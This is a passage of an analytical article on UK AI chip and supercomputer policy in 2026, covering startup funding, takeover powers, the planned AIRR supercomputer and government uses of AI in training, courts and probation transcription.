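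Graphcore has grown since the sale. In *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (2026), Toon wrote that it had nearly 1,000 employees, about twice as many as at the end of 2022, and was moving into a new headquarters in Bristol. It has also opened large development centres in Texas and India, and Toon did not say how many of the new jobs are in Britain. Kendall still counted Graphcore among Bristol's strengths in her London Tech Week speech. Much of the work has stayed in Britain, but SoftBank takes the profits and decides where the company expands.

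### Small stakes in expensive companies

The Sovereign AI Fund usually invests £1m to £10m in a company, and Sovereign AI promises on its website to match the terms that private investors offer. Callosum was its first investment, and OLIX and Fractile followed. The government has not disclosed how much the fund or the British Business Bank put into Fractile (EconoTimes, *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million*, 2026).

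Private investors are working on a different scale:

| Investment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund, for all its companies | £500m |
| British Business Bank, for the Playground Global fund | Up to £150m |
| Graphcore, all investment before its sale | Nearly $700m |
| OLIX, early 2026 | $220m |
| OLIX, July 2026 | A nine-figure sum, not disclosed exactly |
| Fractile, May 2026 | $220m (£165m) |
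| Fractile, November 2026 | $720m (over £500m) |

Fractile raised more in November than Graphcore did in all its years as an independent company, and more than the Sovereign AI Fund has to invest in total. The round valued Fractile at over £5bn, so £10m would have bought less than 0.2% of it. The same sum would have bought at most about 1.4% of OLIX, which was worth more than $1bn, and neither stake would normally be enough to block a sale.

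The fund could compensate for a small stake by attaching conditions, but it has not announced any that would keep a company in Britain. The UK Government describes the startups it supports as "firmly anchored in the UK", meaning that their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of their staff are in the country. Any one of these is enough. The government has not mentioned a penalty for leaving or a veto over a sale. The fund has a right of first refusal at some companies, but this covers only new investment, so it would not block a takeover.

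Fractile and OLIX can raise money elsewhere, so they would have little reason to accept £10m on stricter terms that limited the sale of the company. The companies most likely to accept such limits are those that private investors have turned down.

### Has the Playground Global fund closed?

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Playground Global fund had closed, the point at which investors sign binding commitments. In June, the British Business Bank's *Silicon Valley deeptech VC Playground Global to launch in the UK* still described the £150m as provisional. The Cabinet Office did not include the fund in its December list of what the hardware plan had delivered. The $475m that Playground raised in May was for its separate fourth fund, according to Cooley's *Playground Global Announces $475 Million Fourth Fund* (2026).

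The bank would be the British fund's main early investor, and Playground would choose the companies. It plans to back businesses that have proved their technology and need money to start selling it widely, especially hardware companies and university spinouts. The bank argues that British companies at this stage often move abroad for capital or sell to a foreign buyer just as they become economically important.

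Pat Gelsinger, a partner at Playground, used to run Intel, and the firm has invested in d-Matrix, an American company that makes inference chips. That experience should help it judge British designs, though it may hesitate to back a direct rival to d-Matrix. Playground is now opening a British office, but it has benefited from the kind of departure that the new fund is meant to prevent. It invested in PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company whose founders worked at British universities before setting it up in California.

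The bank's £150m commitment is modest for this market. Nugent (2026) reported in *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure* that European startups working on AI computing, hardware and data centres raised €4.3bn in 2025, up from €1.6bn a year earlier. The commitment is about 4% of the 2025 total, and Playground would probably spend it over several years.

### Can an early customer and patient investors anchor a company?

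According to the UK government's plan, companies find it hardest to raise money when they are turning a working idea into a tested product and when they are moving from their first sales to mass production. A company short of cash at either point may have to accept whatever offer it gets. A public order and patient investors would give it time to refuse.

With more time, a company can also build up a team. Chip designers are scarce, and many would rather change employer than move abroad, so a foreign buyer has a good reason to leave them where they are. Graphcore's growth in Bristol is consistent with this. The extra time is therefore more likely to keep jobs in Britain than to keep ownership there.

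Venture funds normally have to return money to their investors after about ten years, which limits how patient their capital can be. They do this by selling their shares, often to a larger company buying the whole business. The Playground fund and the Sovereign AI Fund could therefore both make their best returns from the kind of sale that ministers want to avoid. The Next Web doubted that public purchases alone would prevent another sale like Graphcore's.

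Fractile already depends heavily on foreign money. Four American investors, Thrive Capital, Lightspeed, Redpoint and Founders Fund, led its November round. Another investor, CapitalG, belongs to Alphabet (Tech.eu, *Lightspeed and Alphabet's CapitalG back Fractile in £500M plus funding round*, 2026), whose subsidiary Google designs its own AI chips. Fractile's largest reported customer would be Anthropic, also American, whose preliminary deal is reportedly worth more than the three December government contracts combined.

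Fractile's high valuation offers some protection, since few companies can spend £5bn on a business that has yet to ship a chip, but Nvidia can. It reportedly spent about $20bn on a licensing deal with Groq that also brought it Groq's founder and other senior staff, while Groq remained nominally independent. A similar deal could take the most valuable parts of a British company without anyone buying its shares.

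Public investment would be more useful if private funding became scarce. Graphcore went almost four years without raising new capital after its 2020 round, and Fractile could face the same problem if its chips are late or investors lose interest in AI. However, £10m would have covered only about three weeks of Graphcore's losses in 2022. To rescue a company of that size, ministers would have to put in far more than usual, just when private investors thought it was a bad investment.

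If the government had given Graphcore a large part of its supercomputer budget in 2023, that might have been a mistake, because researchers would have received chips that most developers had chosen not to use. Investing alongside private funds, as the government did with Fractile, reduces the risk of backing a company that nobody else believes in, but a company with private backers is more likely to have found the money anyway. The Sovereign AI Fund usually invests £1m to £10m, which can make a bigger difference to a young company like Callosum.

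### When can ministers block a takeover?

The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, gives ministers much more power than a small shareholding does. A buyer needs approval before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of work in sensitive fields, including AI and computing hardware. A deal completed without approval has no legal effect. Ministers can also examine smaller stakes and purchases of technology, including licences, and can impose conditions on a deal, block it or reverse it.

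The Act allows ministers to block a sale only if they identify a risk to national security. The loss of jobs, tax revenue or a promising company is not enough on its own. The Act also does not control where a company lists its shares or stop engineers from joining a foreign competitor.

Ministers have used the National Security and Investment Act against buyers with links to China. In 2022 they stopped a Hong Kong company from buying Pulsic, a Bristol firm that makes chip design software. Later that year they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales. By contrast, the government approved SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore after a national security review, Graphcore co-founder Nigel Toon told Sifted.

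The most likely buyers for Fractile or OLIX are American, and blocking an American takeover would be harder to justify and politically damaging. It could also make American investors more cautious about British startups, because they would have fewer ways to sell their shares. The new supercomputer might strengthen the government's case for blocking a sale, because ministers could argue that a takeover threatened the supply of parts or support for a machine the state relies on. They would still have to show that this was a security problem and that conditions on the sale could not solve it.

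A special share, often called a golden share, would be more direct. The government holds one in Rolls-Royce that helps it prevent foreign control of the company, but it has not announced anything similar for a chip startup. A golden share would make it easier for the government to block a sale, but investors would probably pay less for the other shares.

### What happened to Inmos?

Britain did not keep Inmos, the chip company Kendall cites as a precedent. The National Enterprise Board, a state investment body, founded Inmos in 1978 with a promise of £50m, roughly £300m in today's money. The company put its headquarters in Bristol but built its first factory in Colorado, where it made memory chips. Its Newport factory followed in 1982.

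Inmos's memory chips sold well for a time, but the company is best known for the transputer, a processor that went on sale in the mid-1980s. Each transputer had its own memory and four links to other transputers, so engineers could connect many of them to work on one problem, an early version of an approach now central to AI computing. But programmers had to learn a new way of writing software, and Graphcore later had similar trouble winning developers over to an unusual design. Ordinary processors were also improving quickly, and the transputer's planned successor arrived late and fell short of its promised speed.

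Margaret Thatcher's government released the second half of Inmos's £50m in public funding in 1980, then sold the state's 76% stake to the British company Thorn EMI for £95m in 1984. Prices had risen by more than three-quarters since 1978 and Inmos had needed further public support, so taxpayers made little or no real profit. Thorn EMI sold Inmos to the Franco-Italian chipmaker SGS-Thomson in 1989.

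The government had far more control over Inmos than it has over Fractile or OLIX. It could have refused to sell the company, but it sold because its priorities had changed. A state shareholding keeps a company in British hands only while ministers want to keep the shares, and developing a chip can take longer than a government's time in office.

Inmos did leave skilled people behind, as Kendall argued. David May, the transputer's main architect, later co-founded the Bristol chip company XMOS, and Knowles worked at Inmos long before he started Graphcore. Her claim about Arm is weaker, because Sophie Wilson and Steve Furber designed the first Arm processor at Acorn, the Cambridge computer company that Arm grew out of in 1990. Former Inmos engineers may have contributed later, but Kendall did not name the team she had in mind.

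The Newport factory also survived. After several changes of owner it became Newport Wafer Fab, the plant that ministers ordered Nexperia to sell. The American company Vishay bought it in 2024 for $177m, and the hardware plan lists Vishay's British manufacturing among the country's strengths.

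## What will the 2030 supercomputer be?

The new AI supercomputer will combine general-purpose GPUs with several kinds of specialised inference chip. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai will supply the first specialised hardware. By early December 2026, the government had not announced where the machine would go or who would supply its GPUs.

### Two machines at £750m each

Britain is building two public supercomputers with the same headline budget. One is the Next National Supercomputing Service (NNSS) in Edinburgh, which will replace ARCHER2, the national machine for scientific simulation. Labour ministers cancelled the Edinburgh project in 2024 and revived it in 2025.

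The two £750m budgets cover different things. Edinburgh's pays for staff, infrastructure, power and hardware, according to *Next National Supercomputing Service*, a web page from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. UKRI (2026) expects to spend £300m to £330m of it on the computer itself. The AI machine's budget is for building the system and its data centre, and DSIT said it might find more money for running costs.

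| | AI supercomputer | Edinburgh supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Running and training AI models | High-precision simulation, with some AI |
| Processors | GPUs and several kinds of inference chip | GPUs |
| Site | Not announced | EPCC's data centre outside Edinburgh |
| Power | 20–30MW | 24MW |
| Main supplier | Not announced | Announcement expected in early 2027 |
| Opening | First phase in early 2028, full service in 2029–30 | First quarter of 2028 |

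The machines need different hardware mainly because simulation needs more precise arithmetic than AI. A weather simulation runs in many small steps, each starting from the last one's result, so rounding errors can build up. Scientists therefore usually use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. For AI models, 8-bit numbers are often precise enough. They take an eighth of the memory and need much smaller circuits, so far more of those circuits fit on a chip.

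Chip companies are increasingly designing for AI at the expense of simulation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second and about 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. The newer B200 can do more than twice as many 8-bit operations, but only about 40 trillion 64-bit ones. LUMI-AI, a European public supercomputer planned for Finland, shows the same gap. Helenius (2026), in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, expected it to have ten times the AI capacity of the current LUMI machine but less than twice its simulation capacity.

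GPUs can still run both simulations and AI. The University of Cambridge designed Zenith for researchers in both fields to share, and the UK government planned from the start for the Edinburgh supercomputer to run some AI. The specialised chips are less flexible. For example, Lumai's optical processor works at a precision far too low for an ordinary climate model.

### How a mixed-chip machine works

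DSIT wants to build the AI machine around a "spine" of GPUs from an established supplier. It will attach modules of inference chips to the spine, along with storage, a fast network and software to coordinate them. Supercomputing specialists are also moving towards mixed designs, which were the theme of the opening keynote at a major industry conference in Hamburg, according to the University of Manchester's *Insights from International Supercomputing* (2026).

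On a shared supercomputer, a program called a scheduler decides which jobs run where and when. If all the processors are the same, it mostly has to find enough free ones. On a mixed machine, it also has to account for which chips can run each job and how long each would take. Suppose a job needs one hour on an inference chip with a three-hour queue, or two hours on a GPU that is free now. The GPU is slower but would finish two hours earlier. To make that choice, the scheduler needs good estimates of running times, which are hard to get for new chips.

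Many jobs will also use several kinds of processor in turn. A chemist might train a model on the GPUs, then move it to an inference module to generate thousands of molecules. CPUs could discard the impossible ones, and the GPUs could simulate the rest. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes ten seconds to move over a link that carries 100GB a second. This delay hardly matters if the model then runs for a day, but it would matter if the job switched chips every minute.

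Each kind of chip also needs its own software. It would be easiest for researchers if AIRR staff and the manufacturers prepared popular models to run on the inference chips. Researchers could then send requests to a model without knowing which chip was running it, and use the GPUs for unusual code. This would depend on the manufacturers continuing to update their software. If a startup failed, its chips could still work but be unable to run new models, so the contracts should give AIRR access to the source code in that case.

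The supercomputer may later include a quantum computer, which would handle small parts of certain problems, such as calculating the energy of a molecule. An ordinary processor would choose settings for the quantum computer, run it many times, use the measurements to choose better settings, and repeat. Today's quantum computers make too many errors to be useful for most research, so it makes sense that DSIT has left the quantum module optional.

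### What had the government decided by December 2026?

DSIT began looking for a host for the supercomputer on 17 July, according to BTW Media, and set a deadline of 10 August. A research organisation with experience of running a national computing service must lead each bid, so a commercial data centre company cannot bid alone. The host will run the site, but the government will decide who can use the machine. The call was only a request for information, and ministers may still hold a formal competition between shortlisted sites.

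The first phase needs up to 10MW of power by early 2028. The Edinburgh project suggests that this leaves too little time for a new building. Construction there began in June 2026 and should finish in autumn 2027, according to EPCC's *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026). EPCC had already installed a large enough electricity supply at the site by the end of 2020. A similar project that started in January 2027 would finish in about spring 2028, and the computer would still have to be installed. So the first phase will probably have to go into an existing building that already has power.

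The government does not appear to have opened a competition for the GPUs or for the £250m of later specialised hardware. On 8 December, the Cabinet Office said only that it was "advancing" the £750m commitment.

UKRI has set a precedent that could help the government favour British companies in the £250m purchase. In July, it decided that the contract for Edinburgh's hardware was exempt from the Procurement Act, citing new guidance on national security. Like the AI supercomputer, Edinburgh's machine will be used by universities and companies, so ministers could try the same argument again. They would still have to satisfy the security exception in Britain's international procurement agreement.

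Electricity for a machine using 25MW around the clock would cost about £44m a year, or about £220m over five years. This assumes consumption of about 219m kilowatt-hours a year at 20p each, and excludes staff costs.

### How big could it be?

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government gave AIRR's capacity as 21 AI exaflops, where an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The government promised to raise this twentyfold, to 420, by 2030.

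The roadmap did not specify the precision of these calculations, but it can be worked out from Isambard-AI, which supplies nearly all of the 21 exaflops. Each of its 5,448 superchips would have to contribute about 4 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop). That matches Nvidia's peak figure for 8-bit arithmetic with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Real programs rarely reach this peak.

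Edinburgh's target is a much smaller number, but it refers to 64-bit arithmetic. ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University* reported that the new machine should reach at least one exaflop, compared with 0.02 for ARCHER2. Isambard-AI reaches only about 0.2 exaflops on the same measure.

Zenith's size is harder to estimate. It cost £36m and is six times as powerful as Dawn, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*, but BeBeez (2026) noted that its exact specifications were not public. Dawn's peak is about 0.9 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.7 in 8-bit, based on Intel's figures, so Zenith's is probably between 5 and 10 exaflops. Sunrise, a fusion research machine with the same architecture, allows a more exact conversion from GPUs to exaflops. It gets 6.76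 AI exaflops from 672 AMD GPUs, according to UKAEA's *SUNRISE*, or about 10 petaflops per GPU.

The new supercomputer will have to supply most of the twentyfold increase. Find a Tender lists a planned AIRR cloud contract worth £250m, including VAT. Adding £750m for the supercomputer and £36m for Zenith brings the total to £1,036m, which matches the "over £1 billion" budget for the whole expansion and leaves no money for another large machine. If cloud companies charge £2 per GPU hour, the contract would pay for 3,000 to 4,000 GPUs continuously until March 2030, which would provide up to 40 AI exaflops. With the cloud, Zenith and Isambard-AI counted, the new machine would need to supply about 350 AI exaflops to reach the twentyfold increase.

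The £350m left after the specialised chips has to cover both the GPU spine and the data centre. How many GPUs it buys depends on two uncertain prices:

- **The data centre.** At £10m per megawatt, a common rough figure for new buildings, a 25MW site would cost £250m. Adapting an existing one might cost £100m.
- **The GPUs.** The £250m first phase of AIRR bought 6,472 processors, or about £39,000 each, probably including some building work. At the other extreme, The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) described a plan for a cluster of roughly 1,100 GPUs, which works out at about £17,000 each.

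| | New data centre | Existing data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money left for GPUs | £100m | £250m |
| At £39,000 each | 2,600 GPUs, 26 AI exaflops | 6,400 GPUs, 64 AI exaflops |
| At £17,000 each | 5,900 GPUs, 59 AI exaflops | 14,700 GPUs, 148 AI exaflops |

These figures assume GPUs as fast as Sunrise's. The largest is unrealistic because 14,700 such GPUs would leave almost none of the site's electricity for the specialised chips. A spine of about 60 AI exaflops, roughly three times Isambard-AI, is more plausible at today's prices.

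The whole machine could still reach 350 AI exaflops if chips improve quickly. If it goes in an existing building and the £400m for specialised hardware buys as much arithmetic per pound as GPUs do, the full £650m hardware budget would buy about 170 AI exaflops today, at £39,000 per processor. Performance per pound would therefore have to double by the time of purchase. Electricity is an equally tight limit. At about 2kW per GPU, including cooling and networking, 30MW could run 15,000 of today's GPUs, or 150 AI exaflops, so chips would need to do more than twice as much work per watt. Both improvements are possible by 2029, but there is little room for delay or an expensive building. Ministers could make the target much easier to meet by counting 4-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit.

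AI exaflops are also a poor measure of this machine. Fractile's faster memory, for instance, would add nothing to the exaflop count. The government could build a machine that answers researchers' requests much faster than a GPU cluster and still miss its twentyfold target. Publishing how many tokens a second the machine produces on several large models would show more clearly what the £400m had achieved.

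One official forecast puts demand far above what even 420 AI exaflops could supply, but it is hard to believe. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reported that the consultancy Technopolis expected British demand to reach 1.1 trillion H100 hours a year by 2031. The enlarged AIRR could supply about 930m, or less than 0.1% of that. But the forecast also puts current demand at 33bn to 40bn hours a year, equivalent to about 4 million H100s running all year. Technopolis estimated that national facilities met about 15% of demand. That would be at least 5bn hours, while Isambard-AI can supply only 48m. Either the 15% measures something other than hours or the total is far too high.

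### Will it be out of date when it opens?

The supercomputer planned for 2030 could easily be outdated by the time anyone uses it. The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* noted that it was still four years away, and Nvidia will probably release several generations of chips in that time. Existing machines are already falling in the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI went from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th, according to Salmon. The list uses a 64-bit test and leaves out most private AI data centres, so it probably understates how quickly AI hardware is advancing.

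The objection is not decisive, because the government does not have to choose all the chips now. It has committed only £146.8m, about a fifth of the budget, and can commit the rest later. The organisation buying LUMI-AI signed its contract in August 2026 for a machine due in the second half of 2027, so a little over a year can be enough between order and installation. Officials could therefore place the last orders in late 2028 for a service due by March 2030. Those chips might be a generation behind when the machine opened, as chips are in most new supercomputers.

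The building is harder to update than the chips. Nvidia's current 72-GPU racks draw about 130kW each, and it has announced racks that will need 600kW. A room built with pipes and cables for the current racks may not be able to support the new ones. DSIT asked potential hosts for "high-density cooling" without giving a figure. Installing spare cooling and electrical capacity at the start would be expensive, but probably cheaper than rebuilding the room in 2029.

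Waiting for better chips also leaves researchers without new capacity in the meantime. Salmon reported that the consultancy London Economics, in its evaluation of AIRR, found signs that demand was beginning to exceed capacity. Buying in phases is a reasonable compromise, since it adds some capacity in 2028 and leaves most of the money for later hardware. But the machine will then contain chips of different ages as well as different designs, all of which need software support. Older chips can still be useful, because many research projects need more computing time but not the fastest machine.

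### "One of the most advanced in the world"

The UK government promised that the supercomputer would be "one of the most advanced in the world" when it opened in 2030, but did not define "advanced". If it means size, public machines abroad make the claim doubtful:

| Machine | AI exaflops | Processors | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 21 | 5,448 Nvidia superchips | 2025 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 95 (estimate) | About 24,000 of the same superchips | 2025 |
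| LUMI-AI, Finland | About 180 (rough estimate) | AMD GPUs | Second half of 2027 |
| New UK supercomputer | About 350, if AIRR is to meet its target | GPUs and inference chips | 2028 to 2030 |
| Argonne proposal, United States | About 1,000 (estimate) | 100,000 GPUs | No date given |

The current LUMI is slightly less powerful than Isambard-AI in 16-bit arithmetic. If Helenius's figure of a tenfold increase also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, LUMI-AI would be about eight times as powerful as Isambard-AI, but this estimate is uncertain. LUMI-AI will cost €388m (about £335m), including maintenance, which is less than half as much as the British machine, though that price excludes the building. It is one of six AI supercomputers that the EU's supercomputing body has ordered.

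The American proposal comes from Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre near Chicago. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported that the proposed centre would rely largely on private investment, with Nvidia as a partner. The laboratory was still asking companies for ideas in July, so the centre may never reach 100,000 GPUs. If it does, and uses chips like Sunrise's, it will be almost three times as powerful as the British machine would be at 350 AI exaflops. Governments will also announce other machines before 2030.

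Britain has a stronger case if "advanced" refers to the design. LUMI-AI will use one family of AMD GPUs and work alongside a separate quantum computer, whereas the British machine is due to include inference chips from at least three startups as well as GPUs. Few public supercomputers, if any, offer researchers that range of AI hardware. But the variety will help researchers only if the chips arrive on time and the software that coordinates them works.

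## What was announced for workers, courts and homelessness?

The other announcements at London Tech Week were about using AI, and few depend on British chips. Free online training and a transcription tool for probation officers were already running on a large scale, but most of the rest were plans or small trials.

| Measure | Latest position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge AI | Existing scheme; ministers promised to expand it | June 2026 |
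| AI Skills Boost training | 1.7m courses completed | April 2026 |
| AI Economics Institute | Chair named; 33 organisations agreed to share data | June 2026 |
| AI jobs tool and AI tutors | Jobs tool announced; tutors still to reach pupils | June 2026 |
| AI legal assistants | Not yet developed | June 2026 |
| Scheduling tools for criminal courts | Pilots at selected sites | September 2026 |
| Justice Transcribe | In use by over 12,000 probation officers | September 2026 |
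| Homelessness Data Lab | Partners developing and testing projects | June 2026 |

The June entries need some caution because DSIT, the department behind the adoption package, no longer exists. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was scrapping it. Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham spread its responsibilities across government.

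### The £200m adoption package

Half of the package is for Bridge AI. The scheme matches British companies with British AI suppliers and helps the companies with staff skills and "assurance", which means checking that an AI system is reliable. The UK government announced that it was expanding the scheme "with £100m", but Kendall (2026) described an expansion "to £100m" in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*. If Kendall was right, the £100m includes money the scheme already had.

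Another £53m is for new AI adoption projects, including more places like Barnsley, the first "Tech Town". Each AI Growth Zone, an area the government has chosen for data centres, gets £5m to help local businesses and train local people. Kendall also promised an initial £20m for an Early Careers Jobs Alliance, in which unions and employers will study how AI is changing entry-level work. Its first report was due in autumn 2026.

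Kendall admitted that AI puts some jobs at risk. Her most concrete offer was to school leavers in north-west England with few or no qualifications. They would get free summer courses in basic AI skills, and everyone who completed a course would be guaranteed an apprenticeship. The guarantee is a much stronger promise than training alone, but she did not say how many places there would be.

Simon Johnson, an economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, will chair the AI Economics Institute, which will track how AI changes jobs and growth. Thirty-three organisations, including Rolls-Royce, HSBC and BT, also agreed to share information on how they use AI, support their staff and reorganise work.

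This information could be useful, but it will not represent the whole economy. Most of the organisations are large, and several, such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Accenture, sell AI products or advice. A company that has stopped hiring graduates because of AI has little reason to volunteer. To work out whether AI caused a change in hiring, the institute would also need data from similar companies that hardly use AI. Payroll tax records, which cover nearly every employee in the country, would be a good check.

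### Have 1.7 million workers had AI training?

Starmer told London Tech Week that 1.7 million workers had received AI training, towards a target of 7.5 million by 2030. Kendall said the same day that 1.7 million courses had been delivered by April, and the government's press release also counted courses. One person can take several courses, so the number of workers trained is probably lower. If the average trainee took two, it would be 850,000.

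Kendall also used a higher target of 10 million people by 2030. Even if a different worker had taken each course, the programme would have reached 23% of Starmer's target and 17% of hers.

The companies that provide the courses report the number. By January they had reported 1,001,147 completions, according to the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* explainer. The total therefore grew by about 230,000 a month up to April, and at that rate it would pass 10 million in spring 2029. Ministers could easily meet the target if they count courses, although some of the growth may come from new partners joining the scheme.

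DSIT said people could complete the courses in under 20 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government signs more partners to boost AI skills across the country*. Skills England, the government's skills agency, has set a benchmark of six basic skills. They include writing prompts and automating routine tasks (Smith (2026) lists most of the six in *AI Skills Boost*), as well as checking AI output for mistakes. Anyone who completes a course covering all six gets a virtual badge, according to Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark*.

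A 20-minute course that covered six skills would have about three minutes for each. That may be enough to teach somebody not to trust everything a chatbot writes, but it is far less than Kendall's comparison with the Open University suggests, since degrees there take years. One critic told FE Week, a further education newspaper, that the courses' website was hard to navigate and that it was unclear how the courses fitted national digital standards.

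The Next Web pointed out that course completions don't measure outcomes, and that nobody was yet tracking whether the courses led small companies to adopt AI. Counting the people who earn badges would be an easy improvement. A better test would be to ask a sample of trainees six months later whether they were using AI at work, and compare them with similar workers who had not taken a course.

In the same speech, Starmer described the AI jobs tool, which would help unemployed people find suitable vacancies and write CVs. He also described the AI tutors, which are meant to help the 450,000 children on free school meals catch up with better-off pupils. He gave no start date for either.

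### AI legal assistants for the Crown Court

David Lammy, who was Deputy Prime Minister and Lord Chancellor in June, announced the justice measures as a way to reduce court delays. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,200 cases waiting at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*.

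The AI legal assistants would work like digital paralegals for judges, lawyers and court staff. Scottish Legal News' *England* article listed their tasks as summarising documents, researching earlier cases and managing files. The UK government promised to try them in "highly controlled environments" before any use in the Crown Court, but New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) noted that nobody had developed them yet. The Ministry of Justice later published a selection of its AI projects, with figures up to mid-September, which did not include the assistants.

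The government's plan for the assistants to do research and case analysis conflicts with the guidance judges already have. That guidance suggests that AI can help to summarise long texts and do administrative tasks, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis, according to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*.

A language model writes by predicting likely text, so it can produce a convincing reference to a case that never existed. An immigration tribunal reported a considerable rise in fictitious cases in 2025, according to Chambers' *Digital explainer*. The tribunal responded by changing its claim form to require legal representatives to sign a statement of truth. An assistant that could cite only cases from a legal database would avoid invented ones, but it could still misstate what a real case decided. Somebody would have to read the original, which would take up part of the time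 saved.

Lawyers mostly supported the idea but worried about how the government would carry it out. In the Law Gazette, Andrew Thomas, vice chair of the Criminal Bar Association, called for judges, lawyers and investigators to learn the limits of AI. He also warned against spending too much of the justice budget on AI, because earlier court computer projects had wasted hundreds of millions of pounds. Ian Jeffery, the Law Society's chief executive, argued that technology could not replace funding and court staff. This may be the most important objection, because faster preparation will do little for the backlog if cases are waiting for a judge, a barrister or a usable courtroom.

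Lammy and Baroness Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, both ruled out letting AI decide cases. In October, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* committed judges to using AI only to support their decisions, with strict safeguards and robust testing.

### Which cases are ready for trial?

The scheduling tool is more modest and further along. Scheduling, which courts call "listing", is hard because many trials collapse at the last minute, often when the defendant pleads guilty. A court with room for three trials might list four, expecting one to collapse. If all four go ahead, one set of witnesses has to go home. If the court lists only three and one collapses, a courtroom stands empty.

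The new tool is meant to help judges find cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. Carr told a House of Lords committee that AI might eventually predict which trials will collapse, as good listing officers already do. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports that pilots in the criminal courts are under way at selected sites, but gives no results.

Scheduling seems a better first use of AI than legal research. A court can check a prediction against what happened, and a bad prediction wastes a day in court but doesn't change the verdict. Courts would still need to monitor the tool. If it learned that certain kinds of case often collapse, the court might keep giving them the least secure dates, and victims in those cases would wait longer.

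### Where does the figure of 18,750 days come from?

Justice Transcribe records a probation officer's meetings with offenders, transcribes them and drafts a summary for the case file. The government announced in June that every probation officer in England and Wales had it, and that it could free up "18,750 calendar days" a year. That figure is a forecast, although The Next Web reported it as time the tool was already saving.

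The press release did not explain the calculation, but the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), published a day earlier, forecast a saving of 450,000 hours a year. Dividing 450,000 by 24 gives exactly 18,750, so the government almost certainly converted the hours into 24-hour days. Working days would have been a more natural unit. At seven and a half hours each, the saving would be 60,000 working days, or about one week a year for each of 12,000 officers.

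The ministry described the 450,000 hours as a modelled estimate, "not a measure of observed time saved". It depends on how many officers use the tool, how many meetings they have and how much time each summary saves. In a separate estimate based on actual use, the ministry assumed a saving of ten minutes per meeting. If the forecast is based on the same saving, officers would need to use the tool for 2.7 million meetings a year.

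Officers had summarised 800,000 meetings by 2 June and 1.5 million by 14 September, a rate of about 2.5 million a year. That is close to the forecast number of meetings, which is therefore realistic. The claimed saving depends mainly on whether the tool saves ten minutes per meeting. If officers spent five of those minutes correcting the draft, the saving would halve.

The evidence for the ten-minute saving is thin. The Ministry of Justice reported that note-taking time fell by 75% in an early pilot, while *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported reduction of 50%. Halving the time would save ten minutes only if officers used to spend 20 minutes on each set of notes. When the ministry updated its usage figures in August, it still assumed ten minutes and called the result "illustrative".

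McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, writing for the probation inspectorate, also questioned whether less note-taking would lead to better relationships with offenders, as ministers hope. Taking notes by hand may be part of how an officer listens. Saving officers time can also create work for others. When Hertfordshire police tried using AI to draft witness statements, officers spent less time writing, but disclosure staff and prosecutors had more to do because they had to disclose every version.

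### How accurate are the transcripts?

The ministry's headline results from the pilot cover time and staff satisfaction, but not accuracy. Officers have rated the tool 4.7 out of 5 in more than 63,000 reviews, but the reviews are voluntary and cover at most about 8% of the meetings summarised by June. Officers can also rate the tool highly without noticing its mistakes, especially if they read the summary days after the meeting.

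Mistakes in probation records can be serious because officers use their notes to judge how closely to supervise someone and whether that person has broken the conditions of release. A summary that left out the word "not" could make a denial look like an admission.

The legal charity JUSTICE has raised similar concerns about the AI tools that social workers use. It found that some tools invent text to fill gaps in poor recordings and that others delete the audio within 30 days by default, according to Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*. Without the recording, a family has no good way to prove that a transcript is wrong. People on probation would have the same problem with Justice Transcribe if the ministry did not keep the audio, though JUSTICE was not writing about that tool.

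The ministry is also studying whether Justice Transcribe could produce transcripts of Crown Court hearings, which outside contractors now make. The UK government said the study would explore how the tool could meet the required accuracy standards. Solicitor News reported that a minister, when asked how people would find and challenge errors, said future procedures would deal with this but did not set them out.

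In June, immigration and asylum judges were testing a similar tool, and by the ministry's autumn update their whole tribunal had it. Courts are also testing a version for probation officers' pre-sentence interviews.

Although 12,000 officers were using Justice Transcribe, the ministry had not yet published the tool's official transparency record, which should explain how it works and what checks apply. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues recommended a public checklist that the Probation Service would have to complete before adopting any AI tool. For Justice Transcribe, the most useful addition would be to compare a random sample of summaries with the recordings and publish how many contain a serious error.

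### The Homelessness Data Lab

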